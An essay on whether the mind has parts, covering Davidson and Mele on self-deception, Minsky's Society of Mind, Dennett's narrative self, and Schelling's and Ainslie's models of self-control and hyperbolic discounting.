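If Martin goes to the chemist because he wants to stop coughing and believes that the chemist sells cough syrup, his desire and belief cause the trip and make it sensible. His fear of cancer causes him to believe that he is well, but it is not evidence that he is. It does give him a reason to want the belief, which is comforting. Davidson points out that a "reason for believing" can mean either evidence that a belief is true or a reason to want to hold it.

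The cause has to be mental, because if a blow to the head had given Martin his belief, he would be unlucky rather than irrational. Davidson therefore needed a model of how one mental state can cause another without being a reason for it, and he found it in how people influence each other. If you grow a beautiful flower to lure a neighbour into your garden, she may see it, want a closer look and come in. Your wish then causes hers, but it isn't her reason for coming in, and she may not know about it.

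Unlike Plato, Davidson didn't think conflicting desires were enough to show that the mind is divided. He borrowed a story from Freud about a man who moves a branch from a park path into a hedge. On the tram home, the man worries that the branch may be sticking out dangerously, so he goes back and puts it on the path again. Davidson adds that the man thinks the trip isn't worth the trouble, all things considered. To reach that verdict, he must have weighed the danger and the trouble together, so both considerations belong to the same part of his mind. He becomes irrational only when his wish to put the branch back also makes him ignore his own principle of doing what he thinks best, since the wish gives him a motive for ignoring the principle but no argument against it.

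In "Deception and Division" (1986), Davidson gave a similar account of self-deception. Martin accepts that he should believe whatever his evidence as a whole supports. He follows this rule when he looks for a leak in the roof, but fear makes him set it aside when he considers his cough. He still believes he is ill, because that belief keeps giving him a motive to believe the opposite. Davidson thought that nobody can believe an obvious contradiction, such as "I am ill and I am not ill", but that someone can believe each half of it if he never puts the two together. Davidson drew the boundary between parts of the mind wherever someone keeps two such beliefs apart.

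### Parts that share almost everything

Davidson's boundary doesn't separate two inner people, because the parts on either side share nearly all their beliefs and desires. Martin had to know something about lungs, hospitals and death both to believe that he had cancer and to deny it. Davidson called the parts "overlapping territories", and in a later essay he described the self-deceiver as "a single mind not wholly integrated". The boundaries are a way of describing the inconsistency coherently, and he didn't think anyone could find them by introspection.

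Parts like these do not undermine Descartes' claim that the mind is simple, because removing everything that belongs to one would leave very little of the other.

The argument may not establish even this much division. Davidson admitted that humming a tune may bring back a name, although the tune isn't a reason to think of it. This isn't irrational, and few people would conclude that the tune and the name are in different parts of the mind. He also admitted that when people try to change their own desires, their reasons come from outside those desires. If there is a boundary wherever a mental cause isn't a reason, everyone's mind has many boundaries, and drawing one in Martin's mind may only redescribe what he does.

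*Davidson on Irrationality and Division*, which defends Davidson, discusses a simpler explanation of weakness of will from the philosopher John Heil. Suppose a teacher insults a student although he thinks he has better reason not to. Heil says the teacher's desire to insult the student may be stronger than its place in his own ranking would suggest. Davidson could accept this for someone who had no principle of acting on his best judgement, but he thought that anyone who acts for reasons must mostly follow that principle, so he would still want to know why the teacher set it aside this time.

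Masako Ota (太田雅子, 2005) objects that a divided mind is inconsistent with Davidson's own holism, his view that a belief has its content only through its connections with many others. Davidson had recognized that we understand people by assuming that they are mostly consistent, so the more inconsistency we find in Martin, the less sure we can be of what he believes at all. But Davidson thought this was a matter of degree, and that we can understand a small inconsistency in someone who is otherwise sensible.

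The British philosopher David Pears made the deceiving part much more like a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes it as a separate centre of agency. On this view, Martin's wish not to be frightened has become the core of a sub-system that aims to make him believe he is well. It uses what it knows about him to do this, so it really would be a sub-agent. This explains Martin's resourcefulness better than Davidson's account does, because a boundary in the mind doesn't explain how he invents an errand. But it is odd that the sub-agent would protect Martin's peace of mind while neglecting his lungs, which it also needs.

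Pears also thought that a self-deceiver must forget, or hide from himself, how he came by his belief. Davidson replied that Martin's state of mind would then be consistent, and so not irrational. Martin would also be unprepared for the next letter from the hospital.

### Bias without a deceiver

Alfred Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, rejects the comparison with lying that made division look necessary. He points out that people can deceive others by accident. He once told his son that the son's keys were on his desk, because he mistakenly believed they were. In the same way, someone can cause himself to believe something false without intending to and without ever having believed the truth.

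A desire to be well could bias Martin in several ordinary ways. He may dismiss bad evidence, as when he blames the dust, or even take it as good news, as when he decides the hospital would have phoned if the matter were serious. His attention may drift whenever the subject comes up. He may look for harmless causes of a cough and stop once he has found one. Mele thinks Martin deceives himself if his belief is false, his evidence points the other way, and he came to believe it because his desires biased how he treated the evidence.

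The psychologist Ziva Kunda asked 75 women and 86 men to read an article warning that caffeine could give women a breast disease associated with cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Among the men, whom the article didn't threaten, heavy consumers were slightly more convinced. Fear is more likely to explain the women's doubt than years of drinking coffee without harm, because when Kunda described the danger as fairly minor, heavy consumers were just as convinced as other women. Perhaps fear made them read more critically, or less carefully. In either case, they didn't have to accept the warning first and then talk themselves out of it.

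Mele can also explain why Martin seems to half know that he is ill. Martin may believe both that he is well and that there is a fair chance he isn't. These beliefs are consistent, and the second is enough to make someone write a will or leave a letter unopened. On this account, Martin can avoid finding out that he is ill, so he doesn't have to hide the knowledge from himself.

Some psychologists have looked for evidence that self-deceivers hold contradictory beliefs. George Quattrone and Amos Tversky had people keep a forearm in very cold water for as long as they could stand it. They then told some that a higher tolerance after exercise was a sign of a healthy heart, and others that a lower tolerance was. In the second trial, many people shifted in the healthy direction, but most denied having tried to. Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of those people also believed, without being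 aware of it, that they had tried. Mele replies that wanting a healthy heart could have affected how long they lasted even if they had no such belief, conscious or unconscious. The experiment is good evidence that people can be wrong about their own motives, but they can be wrong without also knowing the truth.

In *Self-Deception and the Nature of Mind*, Mark Johnston accepts that self-deceivers recognise the unwelcome truth. He thinks their anxiety then produces the comforting belief through a "mental tropism", an automatic tendency rather like a plant's growth towards light. If he is right, Martin could have both beliefs without any part of him having planned it.

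Critics of these accounts ask why desires bias us only some of the time. Martin would also love to win the lottery, but he doesn't believe he has. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that the best explanation is an intention to acquire one particular belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Mele answers that people guard most carefully against the mistakes that would be worst for them. If Martin wrongly believed he had won the lottery, he might give up his job. He may dread a needless fright about cancer more than a late diagnosis, while someone else with the same cough may dread a late diagnosis more and go straight to the doctor. This is plausible, although it is suspiciously easy to decide afterwards which mistake a person must have feared.

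So we don't have to divide Martin to explain his behaviour. Fear, selective attention and a suspicion that he would rather not confirm can explain nearly all of it, and we need these to explain ordinary thinking anyway. Pears's sub-system would be more tempting if people pursued false beliefs in flexible ways that depended on unconscious knowledge of the truth. Some research suggests that people can pursue goals flexibly without being aware of it, though the Stanford Encyclopedia calls this research controversial. Even if they can, the unconscious goal could belong to Martin himself rather than to a sub-system.

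### A therapy that addresses parts

Some therapists talk to their clients' parts directly, as in Internal Family Systems (IFS), which Richard Schwartz founded in the 1980s. Its practitioners think of the mind as many sub-personalities, or "parts", alongside a core "self" (Redfern, 2026, *Turning attention inside*). Clients turn their attention inwards and try to get to know their parts through a kind of internal conversation. A therapist might ask Martin to be curious about the part of him that won't open the letter. He might answer, on its behalf, that it is trying to protect him.

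Conversations like this are a poor test of whether the parts exist. In *The Rapid and Dubious Rise of the Internet's New Favorite Therapy*, McAllen (2025) describes telling Schwartz in an interview that the approach seemed doubtful. Schwartz asked McAllen to focus on the scepticism, and the interview turned into a therapy session. If even doubts about the method become material for therapy, a session is unlikely to produce evidence against the method.

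Joss, Comeau and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized controlled trial of an online group-based internal family systems treatment*, tested the therapy on 60 people with post-traumatic stress disorder. Half attended 16 weekly group sessions based on IFS, and the other half attended the same number of sessions of a nature-based stress-reduction programme. Everyone also had eight individual counselling sessions. Symptoms fell significantly in both groups, with no significant difference between the groups. People in the IFS group attended more of their sessions and were more satisfied with them.

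Before this trial, researchers had tried the same programme without a comparison group, and the IFS Institute reported that it was "significantly effective" in reducing symptoms. The comparison makes that result harder to interpret. Both groups had counselling and the company of other patients, and either of these, or the passing of time, may explain why patients improved. With only 30 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest advantage for either treatment, so it doesn't show that they work equally well.

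Even a large advantage for IFS wouldn't show that parts are agents. Martin may find "part of me is terrified" easier to say than "I am terrified", because it sounds less like a confession of weakness, and saying it may help him open the letter. A child may likewise sleep better after a parent orders the monster out of the wardrobe. Inferring what a mind contains from what helps it is also risky, because the treatment for dissociative identity disorder that Bachrach and Huntjens describe seems to help by doing the opposite of IFS.

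Martin's protective part would look more like a sub-agent if it reliably steered him away from a clinic that he didn't know was there.

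## Can a mind be made of simpler agents with no central self?

A part of Martin that could steer him away from a clinic would be almost as clever as he is, and almost as hard to explain. Marvin Minsky, an American pioneer of artificial intelligence, wanted to explain minds using parts that aren't clever at all. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he proposed that a mind consists of a great many small processes, each doing something that takes no thought. He called them agents, although most of them have no aims or view of the world and are more like the pump in a washing machine.

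### Builder and Wrecker

Minsky's main example is a child building a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder is in control, but it only switches on three others. Begin chooses a place for the tower, Add puts on another block, and End checks whether the tower is high enough. Add switches on Find to look for a block, Get to pick it up, and Put to place it on top. Get and Put both rely on Move, which guides the arm, and so on down to the agents that work the muscles.

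In the late 1960s Minsky, his collaborator Seymour Papert and their students built a robot that stacked blocks with a mechanical hand and a television camera. They needed several years and hundreds of small programs. One problem was how to stop the robot from reusing blocks that were already part of the tower.

Builder can build a tower even though none of the agents inside it knows how. Minsky compares this to a wooden box that holds a mouse. No single board can contain the mouse, but each board blocks its way in one direction, and six of them block every direction. Minsky calls Builder an "agency" when it is viewed from outside, where it seems to know its job, and an "agent" when it is viewed from inside, where it is a few switches that turn others on and off.

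Samuel Clarke thought that the powers of a whole are only the sum of the powers of its parts. He could have accepted Minsky's example of the box, because we can see exactly how six small obstacles add up to a large one. But he would have asked to see how mindless steps add up to a thought, and Minsky more or less admits that nobody can yet show this in full. Minsky says the mind still seems mysterious because we know so little about how its agents interact.

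Children also like knocking towers down, so Minsky adds an agent called Wrecker. If there is no tower to knock down, Wrecker may activate Builder to make one. The two agents conflict when the tower is high enough for Wrecker but not yet for Builder.

Builder and Wrecker both work under Play-with-Blocks, which competes with Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals. All of these work under Play, which competes with Eat and Sleep. According to Minsky's Principle of Noncompromise, an agent grows weaker against its rivals the longer the agents under it stay in conflict. So while Builder and Wrecker are deadlocked, Play-with-Blocks weakens, and the child may turn to the dolls. If the deadlock continues, Play weakens too. The child has been getting hungrier all this time, so Eat takes over and the child goes to find lunch, though no agent has compared blocks with lunch or chosen between them.

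This explains how the child stops dithering, but not how tall the tower should be. A change of control can sometimes produce an answer too. In *Papert's Principle* (1988), Minsky describes a system for judging which of two things is more. One agent answers "more" when something looks taller and "less" when it looks thinner. If it looks both taller and thinner, this agent gives no answer, so another agent with different information can.

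An agent that loses control may also keep working. A child called to bed may kick the tower over on the way out, since Wrecker needs only one kick, and may then lie in bed imagining building towers.

Minsky made up Wrecker to illustrate his theory, so it isn't evidence about real children, but it does show that a system can get from a conflict to a single course of action without a judge. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought otherwise, writing in a remark that Minsky (2005) quotes in *The Self* that if a community of computers lived in his head, "there had also better be somebody who is in charge", and that it had better be him. For some pairs of agents, though, it is hard to see which could be in charge. For example, See may need Move to push a block aside to tell whether a pile contains two blocks or three, but Move needs See to check that nothing is in the way.

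### What is the idea of a self for?

Minsky thinks that people switch between two views of themselves and are never wholly satisfied with either. In the single-self view, one self does the thinking, wanting and feeling, rather than a crowd of selfless parts. In the multiple-self view, people think, "One part of me wants this, another part wants that", and feel they need to get better control of themselves.

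He rejects the idea of an inner self that feels and chooses for us. He asks what the rest of the mind would be for if such a self existed, and why we would need the self if the rest of the mind can feel and choose. But he thinks the *idea* of a self is useful. We have one body, which can't be in two places, so it makes sense to plan as one person. If Mary tells Jack a secret, she has to remember that Jack knows it and that other people may not. We also couldn't hold anyone responsible without some idea of an individual.

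The idea also keeps us from changing too quickly. Someone who starts writing a book needs to count on still wanting to write it next year. If she thinks of herself as a person who finishes things, she is more likely to finish it, and the description may become true because she believes it.

In his 2005 draft, Minsky adds that each of us has several pictures of ourselves and switches between them. When a car won't start, a mechanic may think of it as a set of moving parts, an electrical circuit or a system for burning fuel, depending on what seems to be wrong. Similarly, a woman may think of herself as a business partner at work and as somebody's daughter at home, and neither picture has to be the real one. But a person with several pictures of herself is still one person, just as the mechanic's three pictures are all of the same car.

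### A little man in the head

Using an inner self to explain how a person sees or chooses creates a problem, because the self's own seeing or choosing then needs explaining. Minsky describes a popular picture in which the senses project a film inside the head, and a self watches it and works the body by remote control. Watching a film is a kind of seeing, so if seeing takes an inner screen and someone to watch it, the watcher needs another screen and another watcher inside his own head, and so on without end. Similarly, if Martin leaves the letter unopened because something inside him weighs the options and chooses for him, we still have to explain how that thing chooses. Philosophers call an inner agent like this a homunculus, Latin for "little man".

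Descartes saw the danger of a regress, at least for vision. He thought a single image forms on the pineal gland, but in his *Optics* (1637) he warned readers not to suppose we look at such images with another pair of eyes inside the brain. He held that motions in the brain simply cause the soul to have a sensation. This avoids the regress but ends the explanation at the soul. Minsky makes the same complaint about any central self without parts, because it contains no pieces that an explanation could use.

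The complaint goes a little too far, because physicists explain a great deal with electrons, which have no known parts, by saying what electrons do. But a few equations describe what an electron does, whereas a soul recognises faces, understands contracts and feels regret. It is hard to believe that nothing further explains such different abilities.

*Competition in the brain* (Dennett, 2008) quotes Dennett's 1978 answer to the regress, which was to keep the little men but make them more and more stupid. Suppose a programmer wants a computer to understand questions in English. She first divides the job among subsystems that remember, evaluate and oversee. These subsystems are homunculi, since each does something that sounds intelligent. She then divides each of their jobs among several less clever homunculi, and keeps dividing until the parts only have to pick the larger of two numbers, which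 a simple machine can do.

The regress is then harmless because it ends. Minsky follows the same rule, replacing any agent that has to do something complicated with a group of simpler ones. Otherwise, he says, his theory would be like a famous nineteenth-century chess-playing machine that had a man hidden inside.

The robot showed that the regress ends for stacking blocks, but nobody can know in advance that it ends for every ability. Feeling pain may be an exception, because even a complete account of which parts do what might leave out how the pain feels.

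By 2008 Dennett thought he had stopped one step too early. A computer's circuits get all the power they need however well they do their jobs, but he now believed that neurons have to compete for energy and raw materials, and that the winners are those that gain influence in their networks. This makes a neuron a little like an agent with interests of its own. He doesn't think it is conscious in any rich sense, since then the fungus that causes athlete's foot would be conscious too. Nor does a neuron have the person's aims. None of the neurons in the woman at the party wants wine or wants to stay sober, so they can't be the two sides of her struggle.

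### The Cartesian theatre

Dennett thinks that many people who reject Descartes' soul still imagine a place in the brain where everything comes together, as if on a stage in front of an inner audience. He calls this place the Cartesian theatre. Ismael (2006) explains in *Saving the Baby* that Dennett rejects this idea because brain research has found no such place, only many separate streams of processing that together control behaviour. In Closer to Truth's *Minsky's Society of Mind*, Minsky gives a reason not to expect one, which is that so much happens in a brain that no part of it could keep track of all the rest.

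Humphrey and Dennett compared the brain to a termite colony. The colony builds elaborate mounds, gets to know its territory and raids other colonies, but no termite is in charge or has a plan for any of this.

A person's experiences could still be unified without a theatre, a single place in the brain where they all come together. A sound and a colour might be co-conscious, Barry Dainton's term for being experienced together, even though different parts of the brain process them and nothing collects the results. The objection to a theatre counts against anyone who thinks the sound and the colour must first meet somewhere, which is roughly why Descartes chose the pineal gland as the seat of the soul.

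### A self like a centre of gravity

If there is no inner audience, what does the word "I" refer to? Dennett (1992), in *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, compares the self to a chair's centre of gravity, a point that helps us predict when the chair will tip over. This point has no mass or colour, and nobody could find it by taking the chair apart. Even if it coincided with one of the chair's atoms, it would be a mistake to say it was that atom. Dennett thinks looking for the self in the brain is a similar mistake. In his view, the self is the main character in the story a person tells about her own life, and we use it to make sense of what she does.

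Dennett argues that a self can be invented without an earlier self to invent it, even though a story seems to need a teller. He imagines a machine that writes novels but, by hypothesis, isn't conscious and has no self. It prints "Call me Gilbert" and goes on to tell Gilbert's life story. Dennett then gives the machine wheels and a camera, and the story turns out to match what happens to it. If someone hits the robot with a baseball bat, Gilbert soon gets hit with one in the story. Such a machine is easier to imagine now that programs write passable fiction.

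Dennett also cites a trick that Gazzaniga observed in split-brain patients. A patient holds a pencil in her left hand, out of sight, and has to name it. Information about its shape reaches only her right hemisphere, which can't speak, but pain signals reach both hemispheres, so she presses the point into her palm. The pain gives her left hemisphere a clue that the object is sharp, and she can start guessing. Dennett suspects that everyone's mind is a bundle of partly separate systems that get by with tricks like this, and that we tell ourselves a story in which we are more unified than we are. This is a large generalization from a few patients, because an intact corpus callosum leaves the hemispheres with little need for such tricks.

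Dennett (2016), in *Artifactual selves*, argues that the self is a fiction of the same sort as the Equator, which is an abstraction and not an illusion.

On this theory, the self has no parts, as Descartes claimed. A centre of gravity is a point, so it can't be divided, although cutting the chair in half creates two new centres. Sebo (2013), in *The Self as a Center of Psychological Gravity*, defends a related view and counts the self's simplicity as an advantage of it. But Descartes held that the self is a substance, and a centre of gravity can't exist without the object whose centre it is.

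### Does the story do any work?

Ismael agrees with Dennett that there is no theatre and no inner object called the self, but thinks a person is more like a ship that steers by a map than a termite colony. A computer uses readings from the ship's instruments to mark the ship's position on the map. It then compares routes to the destination and sends an order to the crew, who could be automatons with no idea where they are. The ship has no captain, but it has something that brings information together and uses it to steer. This lets the ship respond differently to the same reading depending on where it is.

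On this view, a person uses her running account of herself as a map to guide her actions. Ismael objects that Dennett treats this account as having no effect on what the body does.

This isn't quite fair to Dennett's 1992 article, which suggests a use for talking to oneself. Adapting an idea from Julian Jaynes, he imagines an early human who asks a question aloud when nobody is there, hears it, and then the answer comes to him. Speech has connected the part of his brain that had the problem with the part that had the solution. If that is how inner speech began, it is useful, and Dennett and Ismael disagree less than it seems. In Minsky's account, the idea of a self is useful too, because it helps people keep to their plans.

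### Can part of a brain decide anything?

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker object to saying that parts of a brain know, believe or decide things. In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006), they call this the "mereological fallacy", the mistake of crediting a part with something that makes sense only for the whole, such as saying that a wheel inside a clock keeps time. They take the idea from Aristotle, who wrote that it is better to say that a man is angry than that his soul is, because saying the soul is angry is like saying that it weaves or builds.

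Bennett and Hacker argue that what a creature does shows what it believes. If a small girl sees the cat run under the sofa and goes over to look, we can say she thinks the cat is there. Her prefrontal cortex can't go over, look under the sofa or seem puzzled when there is no cat, so they think it makes no sense to say that it believes anything. They accuse many neuroscientists of being secret Cartesians, who have replaced Descartes' mind with the brain but kept the rest of his account.

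In his reply, *Philosophy as Naive Anthropology* (2007), Dennett agrees that it would be wrong to attribute full beliefs to part of a brain. But he says part of a brain can "sort of believe" that there is an open door ahead, just as a young child can sort of believe that her father is a doctor before she really knows what a doctor is. He thinks it is an empirical fact that parts of our brains do things very much like guessing and deciding, and that describing them this way has helped scientists form and test hypotheses.

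Bennett and Hacker answer that explanations built on "sort of" beliefs make only partial sense. The child can at least point to her father when someone asks where the doctor is, but no part of a brain can do anything like that. They make the same complaint about split-brain research. In their view, cutting the connection between the hemispheres explains part of the patients' behaviour, and Sperry and Gazzaniga added nothing to that explanation by saying that one hemisphere is ignorant of what the other can see.

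Bennett and Hacker are right that such talk can pass for an explanation when there isn't one. Saying that Martin's hippocampus remembers his dentist's appointment doesn't help explain how Martin remembers it. But the clock example doesn't show that parts can never do what the whole does. A parliament and its members both decide things. Whether parts of a brain are more like members of a parliament or wheels in a clock depends on what they do, and we can't settle that beforehand from the ordinary meaning of "decide". Bennett and Hacker themselves allow that a leg can hurt, so they don't reserve every psychological word for the whole animal.

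*The Nonsense View*, a book chapter about the dispute, argues that the criticism fails by the critics' own standards and that neuroscientists who know about it don't endorse it. The second point is weak evidence against the criticism, since those neuroscientists are its targets.

### Clever parts and stupid parts

A theory like Minsky's can't easily show that a person is really many agents. A part that only picks the larger of two numbers is simple enough to end the regress of explaining agents by further agents, but it is hardly an agent itself, because it has no aims or view of the world. David Pears's protective sub-system would be an agent, but it would need as much explaining as the whole person.

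Minsky sometimes drifts towards clever agents, which begin to sound like little people again. He says he once kept himself awake at work by imagining that a rival, Professor Challenger, was about to solve the same problem. In his account, his agency Work exploited Anger to stop Sleep. If Work did this deliberately, it would have to know that Challenger annoys Minsky and that annoyance keeps him awake. He also suggests that the larger agencies in a real child might learn to bargain, with Wrecker waiting for one more block in return for a louder crash.

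Minsky can reasonably reply that Work is clever only when viewed from the outside and is made of stupid parts. We can still explain an agent as long as its parts are simpler than it is. So the dilemma doesn't refute the idea that a mind is made of mindless things.

But the reply also applies to the whole child, who may be one agent despite being made of switches. To show that the child is several agents, someone would have to find parts larger than the switches but smaller than the child, each with its own aims and view of the world. Wrecker has something like an aim, but both it and Builder depend on See to detect what is in front of them. If Builder and Wrecker share all their information, they are hard to distinguish from one agent who wants two things.

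### Which parts did Descartes deny?

Descartes would have objected to little in Builder. He could have assigned Grasp, Move and much of See to the body, which he thought could do a great deal without the soul. He claimed only that the thing that understands and wills has no parts.

Minsky disagrees because he thinks mindless agents also do the understanding and willing. If he is right, the thinker is a brain or a whole human being, which has pieces that could exist separately. Builder is a process rather than one of those pieces, so in Descartes' terms it is more like the spinning of a top than a slice of the top. The pieces are the cells that carry out the process, and they are components, not subjects or sub-agents.

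Descartes thought that no machine could do this because none could pass his language test. As Dennett points out, that test anticipated Alan Turing's, which a computer passes if it convinces judges that they are talking to a human being. Programs now hold conversations on almost any subject. A Cartesian can still say that they talk without thinking, but will need a different reason from the one Descartes gave.

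## Is self-control a bargain between competing interests?

A smoker grinds his cigarettes down the waste disposal and swears he has quit for good. Three hours later he is out looking for a shop that is still open. In *The intimate contest for self-command* (1980), the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that people like this behave "as if they had two selves", one who wants clean lungs and another who adores tobacco. Each self would be much larger than one of Minsky's switches and would have its own aim.

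People who expect to change their minds often treat their later selves as they would another person. They put the alarm clock across the room so they can't turn it off from bed. In Schelling's *Egonomics, or the art of self-management* (1978), some smokers carry no cigarettes, so they have to beg for each one. Hiding the cigarettes works less well. A mother can hide them from her son, but a man who hides them from himself will probably remember where they are.

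As a boy, Schelling saw a film about an Antarctic explorer and decided to toughen himself by sleeping with one blanket too few. He was warm when he took the blanket off, but in the night he woke up too cold to fetch it and resolved to put it back the next day. By the next bedtime he was warm again and daydreaming about Antarctica, so he left it off again.

The smoker's conflict is different from an ordinary change of mood. Someone who has just eaten breakfast can still order a sensible dinner, because he wants the meal to suit his evening appetite. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) compares this to having a "superself" who treats each passing self fairly. He finds no superself in the smoker, only selves that take turns in command and object to what the others do. He prefers not to say whether there really are two selves.

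### Why preferences reverse

The American psychiatrist George Ainslie thinks these reversals come from the way we value delayed rewards. As Ainslie (2005) explains in *Précis of Breakdown of Will*, conventional theories assume that a reward loses a constant proportion of its value with each day of delay. Economists call this exponential discounting. Ainslie argues that people and other animals discount hyperbolically instead, which means that value falls roughly in inverse proportion to the delay. The usual formula is:

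V = A/(1 + kD)

Here V is what the reward is worth now, A is its amount, D is the delay, and k measures how steeply the person discounts.

A review of Ainslie's 2001 book *Breakdown of Will* uses the example of a writer like John Cheever, who makes plans in the morning and frustrates them by drinking in the afternoon. Suppose such a writer's k is 1 per day. An evening's drinking is worth 60 to him, and the good day's work he could do if he stayed sober is worth 100 but comes a day later.

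Ten days before the drink, its value is 60/11, or about 5.5, and the value of the work is 100/12, or about 8.3, so he plans to stay sober. When the drink is in front of him, it is worth 60 and the work is worth only 100/2, or 50, so he drinks. His preference switches from the work to the drink half a day before the drink is available, when the two values are equal.

The reversal happens because a one-day delay matters a lot when the alternative is immediate but very little when it is ten days away. An exponential discounter wouldn't reverse his preference. If rewards lost half their value with each day of delay, the drink would again be worth 60 at the last moment and the work 50. Ten days earlier both values would be tiny, but the drink would still be ahead by six to five. A man who discounted this way would want the drink all along and have no reason to lock it away.

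### One drink or twelve

Suppose the writer faces this choice every ten days. If he considers each evening separately, he will drink every time. But he could also treat tonight's choice as a choice about all such evenings. Over twelve evenings, counting tonight, always drinking is worth about 77.3 to him and always waiting about 77.5. Twelve is the fewest evenings for which always waiting is worth more.

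Waiting has the higher total value because the later evenings are far enough away for him to value them sensibly. He loses 10 by waiting tonight, but the eleven later evenings together make up for it. Adding evenings together wouldn't help the exponential discounter, who prefers the drink in every pair and so also prefers it in the total.

Ainslie calls a policy like "no drinking on a weeknight" a personal rule. According to Ainslie (2015), a person with such a rule treats the present choice as a test case for what he will do later. Ainslie compares the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. We can see why by using the writer's figures to add up what each combination of present and later choices is worth to him at the moment when he could have the first drink.

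| Tonight | The next eleven times | Total value now |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks | Waits | 87.5 |
| Waits | Waits | 77.5 |
| Drinks | Drinks | 77.3 |
| Waits | Drinks | 67.3 |

He would most like to drink just this once and keep the rule afterwards. But in ten days he will be in the same position and will prefer the same plan. If he can see this, he has reason to doubt that tonight will be the only exception.

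A lapse is therefore dangerous even if one evening's drinking does little harm, because it gives him evidence that the rule doesn't work. With only twelve evenings in the series, the gain is so small that waiting tonight is worthwhile only if it makes him about 98 percentage points more likely to wait on each later evening. With fifty evenings, 63 points would be enough. A longer series makes the rule easier to sustain, but its strength still depends on how firmly he believes he will keep it.

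Such rules also need clear boundaries. Schelling once allowed himself tobacco only after the evening meal. This worked well until Thanksgiving afternoon, when he had to decide whether the meal he had just eaten counted as an evening meal. He had similar trouble on flights west across the Atlantic, which prolonged the afternoon, and he ate many token sandwiches to satisfy the rule before driving home from skiing. A complete ban on tobacco would have left less room for interpretation.

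Ainslie doesn't recommend living by as many rules as possible. *The Government Within* points out that his book has a chapter on the downside of willpower. If the writer refuses a glass of champagne at his daughter's wedding because it might set a precedent, the rule keeps him from something he has good reason to want.

It may seem irrational for the writer to stay sober tonight for the sake of a prediction. If staying sober were only a sign that he was the kind of man who stays sober, doing it to get the sign would be like pushing a barometer's needle to "fair" before a picnic. Ainslie can answer that the writer's expectations help cause what he does. If he gives in tonight and loses faith in the rule, he will have less reason to keep it next time.

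### How good is the evidence for hyperbolic discounting?

In 1981, the American economist Richard Thaler provided the first experimental evidence of hyperbolic discounting in humans, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Richard Thaler's Contributions to Behavioral Economics* (2017). He asked people how much money they would want later instead of a sum now. They typically valued $15 now the same as $20 in a month, $50 in a year or $100 in ten years. These answers imply annual interest rates of about 345%, 120% and 19%, so people were far more impatient about the next month than about the distant future. Many later studies have found the same pattern.

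The simple formula doesn't fit these answers well either. To match them, k would have to fall from about 4 per year for the one-month delay to 2.3 for one year and 0.6 for ten. The fall may be partly because people discount large sums less than small ones, as Thaler also found.

Ainslie had already found reversals in pigeons. His birds almost always chose a small amount of food immediately over a larger amount a few seconds later, but some learned to peck a key beforehand that kept the smaller, immediate option from appearing. Unlike Thaler's hypothetical questions, the experiment used real food, and the pigeons' choices are unlikely to reflect doubt about whether the experimenter would deliver it.

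Someone who prefers $15 today to $20 later may doubt that the $20 will arrive, and waiting a month involves most of the doubt that waiting a year does. People also tend to discount less when they hear the date of a payment than when they hear how many days away it is, which psychologists call the date/delay effect. A fixed curve relating value to delay can't explain this effect, because the delay is the same in both cases.

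Benhabib and Bisin (2002), in *Self-Control and Consumption-Saving Decisions*, accept that the pattern is hard to reconcile with exponential discounting, but hyperbolic discounting isn't the only alternative. The economist Ariel Rubinstein suggested that people may use a rule of thumb. Ten days and eleven days seem about the same, so they ignore the delay and pick the larger reward, but today and tomorrow seem so different that they choose the earlier one.

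The neuroscientists Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher challenged Ainslie's account more directly by adding 60 days to both delays in a choice. On his account, this should have made people more patient, but they remained about as impatient as before. They seemed to discount from the time of the earliest available reward rather than from the present. *Temporal Dynamics of the Interaction between Reward and Time Delay* likewise describes people as overvaluing the soonest reward available. If this is generally true, then even ten days ahead, the writer might not plan to stay sober.

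Schelling had a different doubt, about whether discounting the future explains these conflicts. It could explain why someone scratches an itchy rash, knowing that it will itch more in a minute, only if the discount rate were something like 100% per minute. And a man who resolves in December to run three miles before breakfast may have forgotten how unpleasant it is to gasp for breath on a cold morning, rather than being unusually far-sighted.

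There is good evidence that people are often especially impatient about the near future, but the evidence for Ainslie's exact curve is weaker. His account of personal rules depends only on the impatience, because any pattern of discounting that makes people impatient now and patient about later occasions gives them a reason to consider those occasions together.

### A planner and a doer

Ainslie's competing interests are in charge at different times, but in 1981 Thaler and the economist Hersh Shefrin proposed a model in which two selves exist at the same time. The "doer" cares only about the present, while the "planner" cares about the person's whole life. Thaler and Shefrin compared the doer to a firm's manager and the planner to its owner. An owner who can't watch a manager all day can offer incentives or restrict what the manager may do. Similarly, the planner can use willpower, which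 is unpleasant, or set rules.

The model predicts that a compulsory pension will make people save more in total. Without the pension, the planner has to keep stopping the doer from spending the money. With it, the money never reaches the doer, so saving it takes no willpower. The Academy cites later research that supports this prediction, but the research isn't strong evidence for two selves, because people might also save more if they don't notice the deductions.

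In *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2006) developed a more general version. A patient long-run self faces a series of short-run selves, who each live for one period and care only about that period. Both kinds of self enjoy the same things and differ only in how they regard the future. In each period, the long-run self first decides how much self-control to exert. Exerting it reduces both selves' enjoyment in that period and changes what the short-run self wants to do. The short-run self then acts.

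The model can produce the writer's reversal without any change in what the long-run self wants. Suppose the long-run self values tomorrow almost as much as today, so that the work is worth about 100 and the drink 60. Ten days ahead, the short-run self in charge that day doesn't care whether the writer gets the work or the drink, so committing to stay sober takes almost no effort. On the evening itself, the short-run self wants the drink. If the effort of restraining him reduces the value of waiting by 30, waiting is still worth 70, and the writer stays sober. If it reduces the value by 45, waiting is worth only 55, and the long-run self lets him drink.

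Fudenberg and Levine can also explain why people are worse at resisting temptation when they are thinking about something else. In an experiment by Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin, people trying to remember a long number were more likely to choose chocolate cake over fruit salad than people trying to remember a short one. We would expect this if remembering the number makes self-control harder. Ainslie's formula contains only amounts and delays, so it would need something extra to explain this result.

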